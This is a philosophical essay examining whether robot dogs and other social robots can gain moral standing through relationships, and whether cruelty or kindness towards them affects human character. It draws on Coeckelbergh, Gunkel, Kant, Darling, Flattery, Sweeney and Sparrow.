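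Suppose instead that a man lives alone and makes the promise to his robot dog with nobody else present. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) counts duties towards oneself among special duties, so perhaps he owes it to himself to keep his word. The usual objection is that a promise to oneself doesn't bind, because the person who made it can cancel it whenever he likes. His promise may be more like a vow to climb a mountain or to keep up a late wife's garden. People take such vows seriously, and he might think less of himself for breaking one. But if he decides after ten years that he has kept the dog long enough, he can give the dog up without anyone's permission.

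## The view that relationships give robots moral standing

Defenders of the relational view, such as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, think ten years in somebody's home could give a robot dog a moral standing that the one boxed in the warehouse lacks. If the man's dog has gained that standing, he isn't free to give it up. They argue for this view largely by criticizing the usual way of deciding who matters.

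### Coeckelbergh's argument from appearances

In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics showed its engineers kicking a four-legged robot, Spot, to prove that it could keep its balance. "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong," one viewer wrote. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) asks how anyone could justify that reaction. Philosophers usually decide whether something has moral standing by checking whether it has a particular property, such as consciousness. Spot lacks any such property, so on this approach the viewer must be confused.

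Coeckelbergh calls this the "properties approach" and doubts both of its steps. We can't directly observe what an animal experiences, and we can't be sure which properties matter. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) asks whether anyone has access to a "Book of Values" that would settle it. People were once confident that slaves and animals had no moral standing, and they were wrong. He also thinks that, on this approach, someone who knows PARO is a machine and still takes care not to drop it can only be seen as irrational.

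His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. We know things only as they appear to us.
2. How a thing appears to us depends on our language, our culture and the way we live with it.
3. "Mere machine" is one of these appearances, and it has no automatic priority over the others.
4. So a thing's moral standing is an outcome of our relations with it, and we can't read it off the thing beforehand.

The second step has the most evidence. In Darling's experiment, a name and a backstory could make people slower to hit a robot bug. Coeckelbergh explains how words can have such effects with an example from the philosopher John Searle. A banknote counts as money because people collectively treat it as money. No individual can change that by deciding to, and Coeckelbergh thinks the same is true of a robot's standing. Our ways of talking about machines belong to what Wittgenstein called a "form of life",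 which changes slowly.

The third step is harder to accept. Although the sensor behind the robot dog's whimper is also an appearance, it explains the whimper and not the other way round. Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of seeing a thing are better than others, as long as we judge this case by case. Here, seeing the robot dog as a machine that whimpers in response to a sensor seems clearly better.

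The comparison with money also creates a problem for the conclusion. If everyone accepts a banknote as money, they can't be wrong that it is money. But Coeckelbergh says people *were* wrong about slaves. If moral standing worked like money, enslaved people would have had none until others granted it, and the slaveholders would have made no mistake. He could reply that he is only describing how people come to regard something as having moral standing. That description may well be accurate, but it leaves open whether they are right.

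### Gunkel and Levinas

Gunkel instead draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. For Levinas, another person's face makes a demand on me as soon as I meet her. I have to respond before I know what she is like, and even turning away is a response. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to machines, which he thinks "can no longer and perhaps never really could be excluded from moral consideration".

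Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, add that after the response, people look for properties that would justify it, and then believe that those properties were their reason all along. The properties are "the outcome and not the starting point". On this account, people let dogs onto the sofa first and credited them with feelings afterwards.

This is often plausible as a description of how people respond. A woman who hears crying from a ditch at night may climb down before she has decided whether it's a child or a fox cub. But if she finds a phone playing a recording, she will stop trying to comfort it, and nobody will think her callous. Although she responded before she knew what was crying, what she found still determined whether she should continue. The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes much the same point in a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote.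 He thinks Gunkel is probably right that we don't usually decide how to treat something by first reasoning about its properties, but he denies that this makes properties unimportant in deciding what treatment is appropriate. The family with the robot dog are in the same position as the woman after she finds the phone, because they already know what they are responding to.

Coeckelbergh is more cautious than Gunkel. He doesn't claim that robots are "others" in Levinas's sense, and thinks that only the experience of people who live with them could show whether a robot can have a "face". He doubts that relations with robots will ever be like that, but allows that robots could be something between a mere machine and a Levinasian other.

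### Balle on spontaneous kindness

A third defence comes from theology. Balle (2021), in *Empathic responses and moral status for social robots*, tries to justify people's empathy for robots without claiming that robots feel anything. He starts from the Danish theologian K. E. Løgstrup (1905–1981), who thought that in our dealings with other people we always hold something of their lives in our hands. Løgstrup called the duty to use that power for their good the ethical demand. We can meet it only by responding out of mercy, trust or empathy before we think about it, so someone who has to remind herself to be merciful has already fallen short. Løgstrup called such spontaneous responses "sovereign expressions of life", and believed that they also help the person who has them by interrupting her self-absorption.

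Balle's argument rests on that second benefit. A friend of his once met two lost tourists in a small town after everything had closed and spontaneously invited them home for dinner. She remembers the evening as one of her best. Balle points out that if the tourists had been actors, she wouldn't really have helped them, but the evening could still have drawn her out of herself. The same could be true of a sufficiently sophisticated robot. So he thinks the ethical demand can reach someone who watches a robot being tortured, and that their rush of empathy can be good even though the robot gains nothing from it. He concludes that people may treat robots as moral patients, but don't have to.

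The robot would be a strange sort of moral patient, one that doesn't matter for its own sake, since the whole benefit goes to the human. It's also unclear where the demand comes from, since nobody holds any part of a robot's life in their hands. Balle admits that separating the two benefits probably goes beyond what Løgstrup intended. He also worries that robots that always fit in with their owners' wishes may make their owners more self-absorbed.

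### Ubuntu and becoming a person

Ubuntu, a relational ethical tradition from southern Africa, is often summed up in the idea that we become persons through other persons. Its followers disagree about robots. Nyholm et al. report that Chris Wareham thinks a robot could become a person just as a human being does, if people treated it as one and welcomed it into the moral community. Friedman worries more about what robots might do to us. She argues that in Ubuntu thought, people become "fully human" by growing in character through relationships of solidarity and reciprocity. In her view, nobody can fully have such a relationship with a robot, so people who replace human company with robots lose opportunities to become better.

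Wareham and Friedman are partly answering different questions, since he asks what robots could become and she asks what could happen to us. But they also seem to disagree about what a relationship requires. On Wareham's account, it may be enough for humans to welcome the robot. If Friedman is right that the relevant kind of relationship has to be mutual, welcoming the family's robot dog could never make it a person, because the dog can't reciprocate. Her reading also fits better with the idea that becoming a person is an achievement, since even a child welcomed by a village still has to learn to be generous.

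### Mixed communities and fellow creatures

Philosophers used relationships to argue that animals have moral claims on us long before anyone made the same argument for robots. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), Mary Midgley called human communities "mixed communities" because they have always included animals. People could tame dogs, horses and elephants because these animals were already sociable and could form bonds with particular people. It also helped that people could tell what the animals were feeling. Midgley notes that a mahout, or elephant handler, who was regularly wrong about whether his elephant was frightened or angry would lose his job and probably be killed.

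The family's robot dog has much the same place in their home as a real dog would. But a mahout learns about elephants by living with one, which tests his beliefs about its feelings, and the family's beliefs about the robot's feelings never face that test. They could believe for five years that it loves being picked up, or that it hates it, without anything happening to correct them, so they mostly learn what they have read into it.

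Cora Diamond's essay *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) looks more promising for robots, because she denied that our duties to people or animals rest on properties such as the capacity to suffer. We don't eat people who have died in accidents, even though it would cause them no pain and the meat might be good. Diamond thought Singer's appeal to interests couldn't explain this. In her view, our idea of a human being includes the idea that people are not food. She said something similar about pets. A pet is an animal that people name, let into the house and talk to, and someone who sees an animal in that way doesn't see it as food.

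The robot dog fits this description of a pet almost perfectly. Perhaps a man who calls it one of the family and then throws it into a skip hasn't understood his own words. But for animals in general, Diamond relied on the idea of a "fellow creature", quoting Robert Burns, who called the mouse whose nest he had ploughed up his "fellow mortal". Burns and the mouse both had to get through the winter, and both were going to die. Coeckelbergh considers a similar doubt about robots, which can't be companions in the word's original sense of someone who shares your bread. Diamond insisted that "fellow creature" isn't a biological term, so people may one day stretch it to cover machines, but they would have to find something that they and the machines go through together.

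Both of these older accounts include a contribution from the other party to the relationship, which the newer one lacks. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, observes that mutuality was fundamental to relational theories in animal ethics, whereas defenders of robots consider only how humans perceive and treat the machine. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hope to stop treating humans as the measure of everything, but Sætra thinks they have done the opposite, because on their view a robot matters only if humans relate to it in the right way.

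### If standing depends on who cares

Suppose a nurse develops a rapport with one of the PAROs on her ward. Sætra asks whether this gives her responsibilities to that PARO alone or to all of them. If she has them only to that one, two identical PAROs differ in moral standing. If she has them to every PARO, because people could bond with any of them, her responsibilities depend on a PARO's capacity to attract affection, which is a property of the robot. Balle accepts the first answer. The standing he defends belongs to a particular robot in relation to a particular person, and it lasts only as long as that person's responses to the robot. It is therefore too weak to create an obligation for the visitor, who has no relationship with the family's dog.

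Critics including Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas make the more general objection that the view is relativist. They argue that without fixed criteria people will reach inconsistent judgements in different settings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that relativism needn't mean accepting every judgement. They quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who uses the term for circumstances in which "standards have to be established cooperatively and renewed repeatedly". Coeckelbergh adds that once a community has established a being's standing, that standing is a social fact, which no individual can change by feeling differently.

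Treating moral standing as a social fact deals with the case of the brother and sister who disagree about the robot dog, since neither of them gets to decide. But the community they live in treats robots as things, as Coeckelbergh himself says, so on this view the dog has no standing for now, however much the girl loves it.

The appeal to social facts also fails to protect anyone whom a whole community has agreed to ignore. An orphan nobody is fond of would lose his moral standing if it depended on affection, and enslaved people would have lost theirs if it depended on what their society declared. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that their approach helps us criticise such exclusions. Industrial farming, for example, defines pigs as raw material, and they want us to notice how language and technology turn a "who" into a "what". This is a good criticism of how we treat pigs because the description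 leaves something out, and the obvious candidate is what the pig's life is like for the pig. It is much less clear what people leave out when they describe the robot dog as a product with a sensor in it.

In *On and beyond artifacts in moral relations*, Tollon and Naidoo try to fix the view without giving it up. They agree with Coeckelbergh that moral concern shouldn't rest on properties, but they think his account "problematically upholds moral relativism". Drawing on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault, they propose that we also consider power, so that we can call some relations violent and condemn them even if a society accepts them. We could then say that slavery was wrong even when it was accepted. But we need some way to distinguish violence from other uses of force. A carpenter who hits a nail isn't violent towards it, and the difference between the nail and a slave surely lies in the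 slave's properties.

Levinas offers a better defence of the orphan's moral standing. On his view, encountering the boy's face puts the staff under an obligation whether or not they feel anything for him, so their indifference is a failure to respond to his claim, not evidence that he has none. But this defence also makes affection irrelevant to moral standing. If a robot dog can obligate people in this way at all, then the dog in the warehouse obligates whoever opens its box, and the family's five years with their own dog add nothing to its standing.

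### Standing made to order

If relationships give robots moral standing, a company could create that standing by getting people to form relationships with its robots. It could sell ten thousand robot dogs, wait for the owners to become attached, and charge a monthly fee to keep each dog running. Sætra points out that people also bond with far simpler objects, such as a child's security blanket or the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*. Someone would have to decide which of these bonds count, and Sætra doesn't see who that would be.

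Balle expects companies to stage empathy, perhaps to put a friendly face on a system for harvesting people's data. He still thinks that empathy prompted this way can sometimes be good, because people already manipulate one another's sympathy and we don't conclude that sympathy is worthless. He's right. If a fraudster invents a sick child, a stranger who sends money may have acted generously. But her generosity doesn't create a child for her to have duties to, so once she discovers the fraud, she owes the child nothing more.

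A defender of the relational view might refuse to count bonds that someone has engineered for profit. This would fit Coeckelbergh's advice to examine the conditions under which a thing comes to seem like more than a thing, since marketing is one of those conditions. But the family's bond with their robot dog would then be among the first excluded, because the dog's makers set out to create that bond.

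### Which relations count

Sætra calls the relational view a "camouflaged" version of the properties approach because how we relate to a thing depends on its properties, so those properties still determine whether it has moral standing. For example, people bond with PARO more readily than with a filing cabinet because PARO has fur and large eyes and cries out. Abootaleb Safdari made a similar complaint in 2025, calling Coeckelbergh's version of the view "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach it was meant to replace.

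Gunkel and Coeckelbergh replied the same year that they had never meant to do without properties. Properties still matter, they argue, but only as they appear to us within a relationship. They also turn Sætra's charge around, saying that the properties approach is the camouflaged one, because people first decide whom to include and then choose a property that supports their decision.

People do sometimes decide how to treat a group first and then find traits that justify it, as when men who didn't want women to vote claimed that women were less capable of reason. But learning about a trait can also come first. Coeckelbergh himself mentions that scientists keep finding out new things about fish. An angler who gives up fishing after reading that fish can feel the hook has changed his behaviour because of something he learned about them. He hasn't formed a relationship with any fish, and he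 may not even like them.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that the angler has learned only how fish appear to scientists, because nobody has access to things as they are in themselves. But that limit would apply to everything we know, including what we know about stones and boots, so it gives us no reason to trust the family's impression of their robot dog over that of the technician who repairs it.

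Müller's paper *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021) concludes that the turn to relations is "ultimately unmotivated", though Müller accepts that knowing who has moral status is a real problem. That seems a fair verdict on the argument from uncertainty. If we aren't sure whether a crab feels pain, we have a reason to study crabs and to be careful with them in the meantime, but not to think that a crab's moral standing depends on our relationship with it.

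### A duty or a reason for caution

Most defenders of the relational view do not claim that anyone has a duty to be kind to a robot. Coeckelbergh concludes that we should be less certain about the moral standing of robots, and more patient and cautious in deciding it. In 2010 he expected that we would come to owe some robots something, but he thought nobody could say what without looking at a particular relationship. If an elderly woman is very attached to her PARO, a robotic seal, Coeckelbergh suggests that we discuss that relationship rather than the seal's moral standing. Balle permits us to treat a robot as a moral patient but does not oblige us to. Gunkel refuses to exclude machines from moral consideration, but we can consider something carefully and find that we owe it nothing. According to Nyholm et al., Müller has already reached that conclusion about robots, because he thinks that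 we can no more wrong a robot than a pencil or a toaster, although we can wrong an owner who is attached to one.

Caution is reasonable advice, and it might be enough to make the visitor put his foot down. But Coeckelbergh's reason for it doesn't come from relationships. He suggests responding directly to a machine's apparent suffering, "just in case the suffering is real". Whether it is real depends on what is going on in the machine, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

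Even if the relational view were true, and five years with the family had given their robot dog moral standing of its own, it wouldn't follow that anyone owed it kindness. The visitor might owe it respect, and might wrong it by kicking it. But kindness serves the good of whoever receives it, and a relationship with the family doesn't give the dog a good of its own. Giving it a basket by the radiator would leave it no better off than the identical dog in the warehouse.

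## Whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people and animals

Kicking the robot dog might make the visitor more willing to kick a real dog or hit a child, even though it can't make the robot's life worse. If it does, he has a good reason not to kick the robot, regardless of who loves it. Immanuel Kant made this kind of argument about real dogs in the eighteenth century. His argument is now probably the best-known case for protecting robots among people who think robots feel nothing.

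### Kant's old dog

Kant thought that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have moral status. Dogs can feel but can't do that, so in his view nobody owes them anything directly. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant said the man breaks no duty to the dog but "damages in himself that humanity which it is his duty to show towards mankind", and that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with ...". Flattery quotes this passage from Kant's lectures in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*.

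The remark about becoming hard is a prediction. If Kant is right, the man has a reason to spare his dog for the sake of the people he will meet later. The remark about damage concerns the man himself. Kant explained it more fully in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he wrote that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps him treat people well. He thought people have a duty to themselves to prevent this.

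If the man lives alone on an island and will never see another person, one claim can hold without the other. Shooting the dog can't make him hard in his dealings with people, because he has none. But it may still dull his sympathy, and then he has failed in his duty to himself. The claim about duty also depends on psychology, because he fails in this way only if the shooting dulls his sympathy. But the evidence need only show a change in him, whatever he does afterwards.

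Kant argued that we should not be cruel to animals because it makes us more likely to be cruel to people. Regan objected that such views leave out the wrong done to the animal itself. His objection does not apply to a robot dog if it has no interests, so Kant's argument may suit robots better than animals.

### From dogs to robots

Darling applied the argument to robots in 2012. She started with parents who stop their toddler from kicking a robotic pet, partly to save an expensive toy but also because they worry that the child will go on to kick a cat or another child. Darling thought that adults might need similar rules, because even people who know how a robot works may not fully distinguish lifelike things from living ones. She also worried that a child who loves her robot at home might find it traumatic to see older children "torture" one like it in the playground.

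David Levy, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued in 2009 that the way people treat robots sets an example. If children see their parents scream at a robot or hit it, they may come to think that it is acceptable to treat people like that. Parents may teach their children this lesson even if hitting the robot has no effect on the parents themselves. Someone who kicks a robot in private sets no example, but may still become more callous.

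Levy concluded that robots should have rights. Darling thought only that lawmakers might one day consider protecting robots with something like animal abuse laws.

*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Université de Montréal published in 2018 after workshops with more than 500 people, includes a similar concern. It holds that the development of AI "should not encourage cruel behavior" to any robot "designed to resemble human beings or non-human animals in appearance or behavior". The rule is addressed to the people who develop robots, not to those who mistreat them. The Declaration doesn't explain what is wrong with such cruelty, but it lists the rule under solidarity, among rules meant to protect relationships between people, rather than under the principle of well-being, which covers "all sentient beings". This placement suggests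 that the duty is indirect.

### What the argument assumes

Flattery sets out the robot version roughly as follows:

1. People who regularly mistreat robots that seem sentient become more likely to mistreat other people.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat others.
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating robots that seem sentient.

The first premise is about what people do regularly, so it gives the visitor little reason not to kick the robot once. The second premise seems safe as long as it allows exceptions, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first.

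Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, think comparing robots to animals is misleading. They accept that people become attached to both and get help from both, but point out that animals suffer and robots don't. Flattery replies that this difference doesn't matter to an argument like Kant's. Kant was worried about the effect on a person of ignoring signs of suffering, not about the dog for its own sake, and a robot can give those signs without suffering.

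Sweeney makes a related objection, that people believe a dog yelps because it is in pain but don't believe this of a robot dog. So kicking robots doesn't get a man into the habit of hurting things he believes can feel. She adds that if a father hits his laptop when it crashes, we needn't expect his children to conclude that they may hit people.

Unlike a laptop, a social robot can whimper, and Flattery thinks people's moral reactions depend more on what they see and hear than on what they believe. In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia dismembered hitchBOT, a simple robot built to hitchhike across several countries, and many people's reactions were clearly moral. The people in Geneva who refused to destroy their Pleos also knew the robots felt nothing. According to Flattery, such reactions normally help stop us from hurting one another, and someone who keeps suppressing them around robots may weaken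 them.

His examples show that robots provoke these reactions, but not that overriding a reaction in one setting weakens it everywhere. A surgeon has to get used to cutting into people, but this doesn't make her more likely to stab someone outside the operating room. She has learned when her reluctance is out of place. People who kick robots might likewise learn that reluctance is out of place with a whimpering machine. Their beliefs about robots would then matter after all, even if their reactions took a while to change.

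### Evidence from robots, animals and video games

As of 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots makes people more likely to mistreat one another. In the experiments where people struck robots or switched them off, researchers recorded what participants did to the robot but not how they treated anyone afterwards. The case for the first premise therefore relies on comparisons.

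Danaher expects good evidence on this question to be hard to get. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019), he points out that violence has many causes, that studies of violent media often find weak effects, and that researchers and funders may favor a particular conclusion. Flattery adds that an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study of whether participants go on to assault people. But researchers could test for milder effects. They could have one group hit a whimpering robot every week for several months while another group hit a silent one, then compare how quickly each group helped a man who had dropped a box on his foot.

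Sweeney cites a 2021 study of children who had practised ways of talking with artificial agents. She reports that these habits didn't appear to carry over into the children's general conversation with people. That is mildly reassuring for parents whose children order a voice assistant around, but the finding may not extend to children who learn to ignore a robot's cries.

The evidence about animals is more worrying. People who abuse animals are more likely to be violent towards people, and Flattery calls the research support for this link significant. Darling points to reporting laws in many American states that recognise a connection between animal abuse and child abuse.

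As Sweeney points out, this is a correlation, and something else may explain both kinds of cruelty. A boy whose father beats him may take it out on the dog and, ten years later, on his girlfriend. Or he may have little empathy for anyone. In either case, stopping him from kicking the dog would protect the dog but might not make the girlfriend any safer. Flattery accepts that research hasn't shown the direction of causation. He thinks it plausible that abusing animals shapes how some people later treat humans, and that in others it entrenches an existing lack of empathy. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither establishes how many people are affected or how much.

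Johnson and Verdicchio mention farmers and abattoir workers, who kill animals for a living without attacking their families. The evidence about them is mixed. Coghlan and colleagues, who examined whether social robots could make people kinder or crueller, note that some studies have found more aggression and less empathy among slaughterhouse workers. The work may have caused this, but people who can stand such a job may have been more aggressive and less empathetic to begin with.

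Violent video games resemble violence against robots in that the player knows nobody is in pain. The American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution on such games, which Flattery quotes, reports an association with more aggressive behaviour and with less empathy and "moral engagement". Other studies, including one from 2019, found no such link to aggression. Nobody has conclusively shown that the games cause real-world violence.

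Sweeney thinks the history of this debate should make us wary. After several American school shootings in the late 1990s, the press published almost 200 articles linking them to shooting games. Many of the killers had been depressed and isolated at school, but the articles gave this much less attention. She also cites research in which adolescents who played computer games, including violent ones, were closer to their families and had good mental health. She treats this as evidence that games help adolescents develop. But this is also a correlation, and contented teenagers may have more time and friends to play with.

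Whether robots are more like animals or more like games depends on what coarsens people. If seeing and hearing apparent suffering coarsens them, kicking a robot dog could be nearly as bad for someone as kicking a real one. If the harm comes from knowingly causing pain, mistreating robots should do no more damage than playing games. Flattery and Sweeney disagree about this, and neither has evidence that would settle it. Flattery prefers the comparison with animals, partly because robots have bodies and people seem to respond differently to a physical thing than to a character on a screen. Sweeney thinks it matters whether people know they are causing pain. In her view, a person who enjoys destroying his robot is no more emotionally prepared to hurt a living thing than anyone else.

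Sweeney also raises the possibility that hitting robots would make people *less* violent by giving them a safe way to let out aggression. She presents this as speculation, but so far the opposite prediction isn't much better supported.

### Small children and real dogs

Sweeney's objection about belief is least convincing for very young children, because they may not hold the belief. Darling reports that small children are often confused when asked whether a robot feels pain. If a three-year-old kicks the family's robot dog and it whimpers, as far as she can tell she may have hurt a dog. She hasn't learned to treat machines differently from animals, so she has no reason not to apply what she learns from one to the other.

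Coghlan and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion. Focusing on robot animals, they find some reason to think that social robots could affect people's virtues and vices, especially through children's moral development and the way people respond to animals. The argument seems most plausible when it concerns the treatment of animals. A robot dog looks more like a dog than like a person, so a young child who mistreats one is probably more likely to start mistreating real dogs than to start mistreating her classmates. She could also be hurt, since a real dog may bite if she pulls its tail.

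Her parents therefore have good reason to stop her without waiting for a study. Stopping her takes almost no effort, and they would also stop her from hitting a doll with a hammer while shouting at it. Sweeney would probably agree, since she accepts that adults can discourage behaviour that the law should leave alone.

A robot pet could also teach a child bad habits without any cruelty. A family can switch off their robot dog and leave it in a cupboard for a fortnight while they go on holiday. A child who learns to look after pets this way might be careless with a hamster, even if they have always been gentle with the robot.

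Feelings for robots might also lead people to treat animals better. In her essay for the RSPCA, Darling explores whether these feelings could make it harder to ignore the contradiction between what people say they value and how they treat other creatures. Someone who feels bad about a toy dinosaur might start to wonder about the chicken on his plate. But he might not, since people already love their dogs and eat pigs.

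### Coeckelbergh's Kantian dog

Coeckelbergh has tried to use Kant's example without depending so heavily on predictions about violence. He calls a robot a "Kantian dog" if we believe that it has no moral status of its own, or don't know whether it has any. He thinks we should give such a robot what he calls "indirect moral standing" if any of these conditions holds:

- Other people would regard someone who mistreated it as a bad person, or as likely to do bad things to humans.
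- Somebody has become attached to it.
- Somebody needs or values it as a partner in a worthwhile game or task.
- The people who use it seriously doubt whether it lacks moral status.

"Indirect moral standing" is a confusing name, because a robot can have it without mattering for its own sake. Most of the conditions describe indirect duties. If a blind man relies on a robot guide, for example, people owe it to him not to break the robot. But the condition about doubt describes caution about a possible direct duty to the robot, because someone who holds back in case the robot can suffer is acting for its sake.

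The condition about bad people is the closest to Kant. Coeckelbergh discusses the same conditions for an octopus and suggests we wouldn't trust a person who tortured one to be in a room with our child. Most parents would feel the same about a man who regularly tortured robot dogs. But other people's opinions are a weak basis for a duty, because communities often misjudge what corrupts people. Over the past century, politicians have blamed radio, comic books and rock music for making the young immoral.

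Even if the parents are right about the man, his behaviour may be a sign of cruelty and not a cause of it. They would have good reason to keep their child away from him, but taking away his robots would make his cruelty harder to notice without making him any safer. Whether cruelty to a robot is bad in itself, as an expression of character, is a separate question from whether it leads to harm later.

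### Nyholm on respect for humanity

Nyholm also starts from Kant, but his argument doesn't depend on cruelty to robots leading to cruelty to people or animals. *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots*, a review of his 2020 book, describes his view that people should show some restraint towards robots that look or behave like humans or animals. They owe this restraint to beings with moral status, not to the robots. Nyholm draws on Kant's "formula of humanity", the principle that we should treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. On this view, an attack on a humanlike robot offends against the humanity in all of us.

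Mistreating a robot can insult the people it resembles, even if it doesn't lead anyone to mistreat them. Protesters who burn an effigy of a politician insult her, although the effigy feels nothing and nobody goes on to attack her. A man who built a robot that looked like his ex-wife so he could beat it would insult her in much the same way, and perhaps other women too.

But resemblance alone doesn't make an act disrespectful. Engineers smash human-shaped dummies into walls to make cars safer, and nobody thinks this shows contempt for humanity. The effigy is an insult because the protesters mean it to stand for the politician, and everyone watching understands that. Sparrow argues similarly, in a 2017 article on sexual violence against robots, that abusing a robot can encourage the abuse of women only if it represents that abuse. Flattery replies that people may represent such things without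 being aware of it. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test.

Nyholm's argument also fits the family's robot dog less well than it fits a humanoid robot. The review *Humans and Robots* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his book concentrates on humanoids, and Kant's formula is about humanity, which a robot dog doesn't resemble. To cover the dog, Nyholm has to appeal to respect for real dogs, which needs a basis other than the formula. He is cautious even about humanoids. Another review, also titled *Humans and Robots*, complains that he says the formula "could" require some respect for robots without saying whether it does.

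### What would follow if the premise were true

If a long and careful study found that people who kick lifelike robots every week become rougher with other people and with animals, people would have a duty not to make a habit of kicking robots. They would owe this duty to the people and animals they might otherwise hurt, not to the robots. Similarly, a driver's duty not to drink too much is owed to other people on the road.

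This duty would apply even in an empty house, because the visitor would keep his habits after he left. That may explain why kicking the dog there still seems wrong to some people who don't believe the dog can be wronged.

But the duty would depend very little on affection. It would cover the robot dog in the warehouse as much as the one in the kitchen, and even a robot that everybody disliked, if its whimpers were convincing. It would also forbid cruelty without requiring kindness. The family could switch their dog off and take it to be recycled without doing anything wrong, as long as they weren't cruel in doing so. They would have no duty to repair it or rescue it from a fire.

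The duty could even turn into its opposite. If Sweeney's speculation that hitting robots makes violent people gentler were right, the same concern for potential victims would be a reason to give such people robots to hit. Nobody who thinks the dog itself deserves protection could accept that.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh complain that arguments of this kind protect robots only for the benefit of humans. Gunkel objects that this treats "others" as instruments. Flattery answers that the complaint begs the question. His argument is meant for people who think that robots have no moral status, and using a thing without moral status as an instrument doesn't wrong it. He is right, but this also means his argument can't support the claim that people owe kindness to robots.

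### Protecting robots or redesigning them

Property law already forbids a visitor to smash a family's robot dog, but it doesn't stop the family from smashing it themselves. Flattery notes that a law based on Kant's argument would forbid that too, just as laws against animal cruelty forbid people to beat dogs they own.

Darling saw several problems with such a law. If it covered only robots designed for social interaction, it would leave out the mine-clearing robot, even though that robot upset the colonel more than most toys would have. Lawmakers would also have to define mistreatment, and restricting what people may do with their own robots could discourage investment in making them.

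Sweeney thinks the supposed harm is too uncertain to justify limiting anyone's freedom. She points out that we allow boxing, in which people get hurt, and let children watch it. Teaching a child to destroy her teddies in sacrificial ceremonies would be bad parenting, but no law forbids it, and disapproval may be enough for robots as well. She also fears that giving robots rights would hold back their use in care homes. A broad set of rights might well do that, but a ban on torturing PARO would hardly interfere with the nurses' work.

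Flattery himself worries that this reasoning could justify too many bans. Alcohol and stressful jobs also make people treat one another badly, and few of us want to ban everything that does. He suggests that a law could cover only the most lifelike robots. That would narrow the ban, but legislators would still need a reason to start with robots when they have much more evidence about alcohol.

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that, even if cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller, governments could require companies to design robots that look less human and show no signs of suffering. That might be a better response. It wouldn't work for animals, because a dog that couldn't show its pain would still feel it.

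Flattery's main remaining doubt about his own argument is very similar. People who accept it want to protect lifelike robots in order to protect humans from a danger the robots create, when it would be safer to make fewer of them. He therefore proposes that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience. A transparent panel showing a robot dog's circuits wouldn't be enough, since people react to a whimper even when they know a machine produced it. He is concerned with robots that provoke reactions people can't help having, and isn't trying to stop people from choosing to treat a Roomba as a pet.

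In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher is more sceptical of redesign. He agrees that design could reduce any harm, but he thinks people tend to identify with anything that seems to act for itself, as robots more or less do. He also expects roboticists to keep building machines that simulate suffering, whatever philosophers recommend.

The family's robot dog is an easier case than he suggests, because its makers could remove the sensor that triggers the whimper and change nothing else. The dog would still meet the family at the door. If the first premise is true, the makers should remove the sensor unless the whimper does some good that outweighs the risk. PARO's cries might do such good if they prompt a patient to hold it more gently.

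## What cruelty and kindness to robots show about character

If kicking robots never made anyone rougher with people or animals, Kant's prediction would be false, and the visitor would have one less reason to leave the robot dog alone. Many people would still think badly of him for wanting to kick it. Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, can explain why. Virtue ethicists think that living well depends on having good character traits, such as kindness and courage. They judge an act partly by the trait it comes from, so they can fault an act that harms nobody if it comes from a bad trait.

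In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu point out that people use virtue ethics to make two arguments about robots. The first is that mistreating a robot gives a person worse habits. This depends on the same missing evidence as Kant's prediction. The second is that mistreating a robot expresses a vice, whatever happens afterwards. They compare this with a single lie, which is dishonest as soon as someone tells it, even though its effect on their character over the years is hard to predict.

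### How a harmless act can be cruel

The second argument's main defender is Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who accused owners of robot pets of deluding themselves. His *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) starts from the Boston Dynamics video of Spot. The video had about 20 million views by then, and many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the man who kicked it cruel. Küster's *I saw it on YouTube* quotes one commenter who asked the company what the robots had ever done to it. According to CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015), the animal rights group PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

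Sparrow accepts that Spot felt nothing and that some viewers saw nothing wrong, so he describes cases that he expects more people to object to. In one, a man buys a robot dog in order to beat it. The robot flinches, cowers and cries out, and he gets more and more enraged until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another, a man has two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is polite to the white one and handles it gently, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this both racist and wrong.

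In a third case, your ex-partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out, and so not only because it would upset you. He adds that it is unclear why you should be so upset unless there was already something wrong with the act.

He reasons that virtues and vices consist partly of thoughts, emotions and fantasies. He writes that "only a cruel person would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot", so we can judge the man with the bat without knowing what he does next.

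The butlers are the most convincing case. If the two robots differ only in colour, their owner must be treating them differently because of what the colours stand for. The man with the bat is harder to judge, because people thump printers in a rage without being cruel. But he keeps going when the dog cowers, which counts against him.

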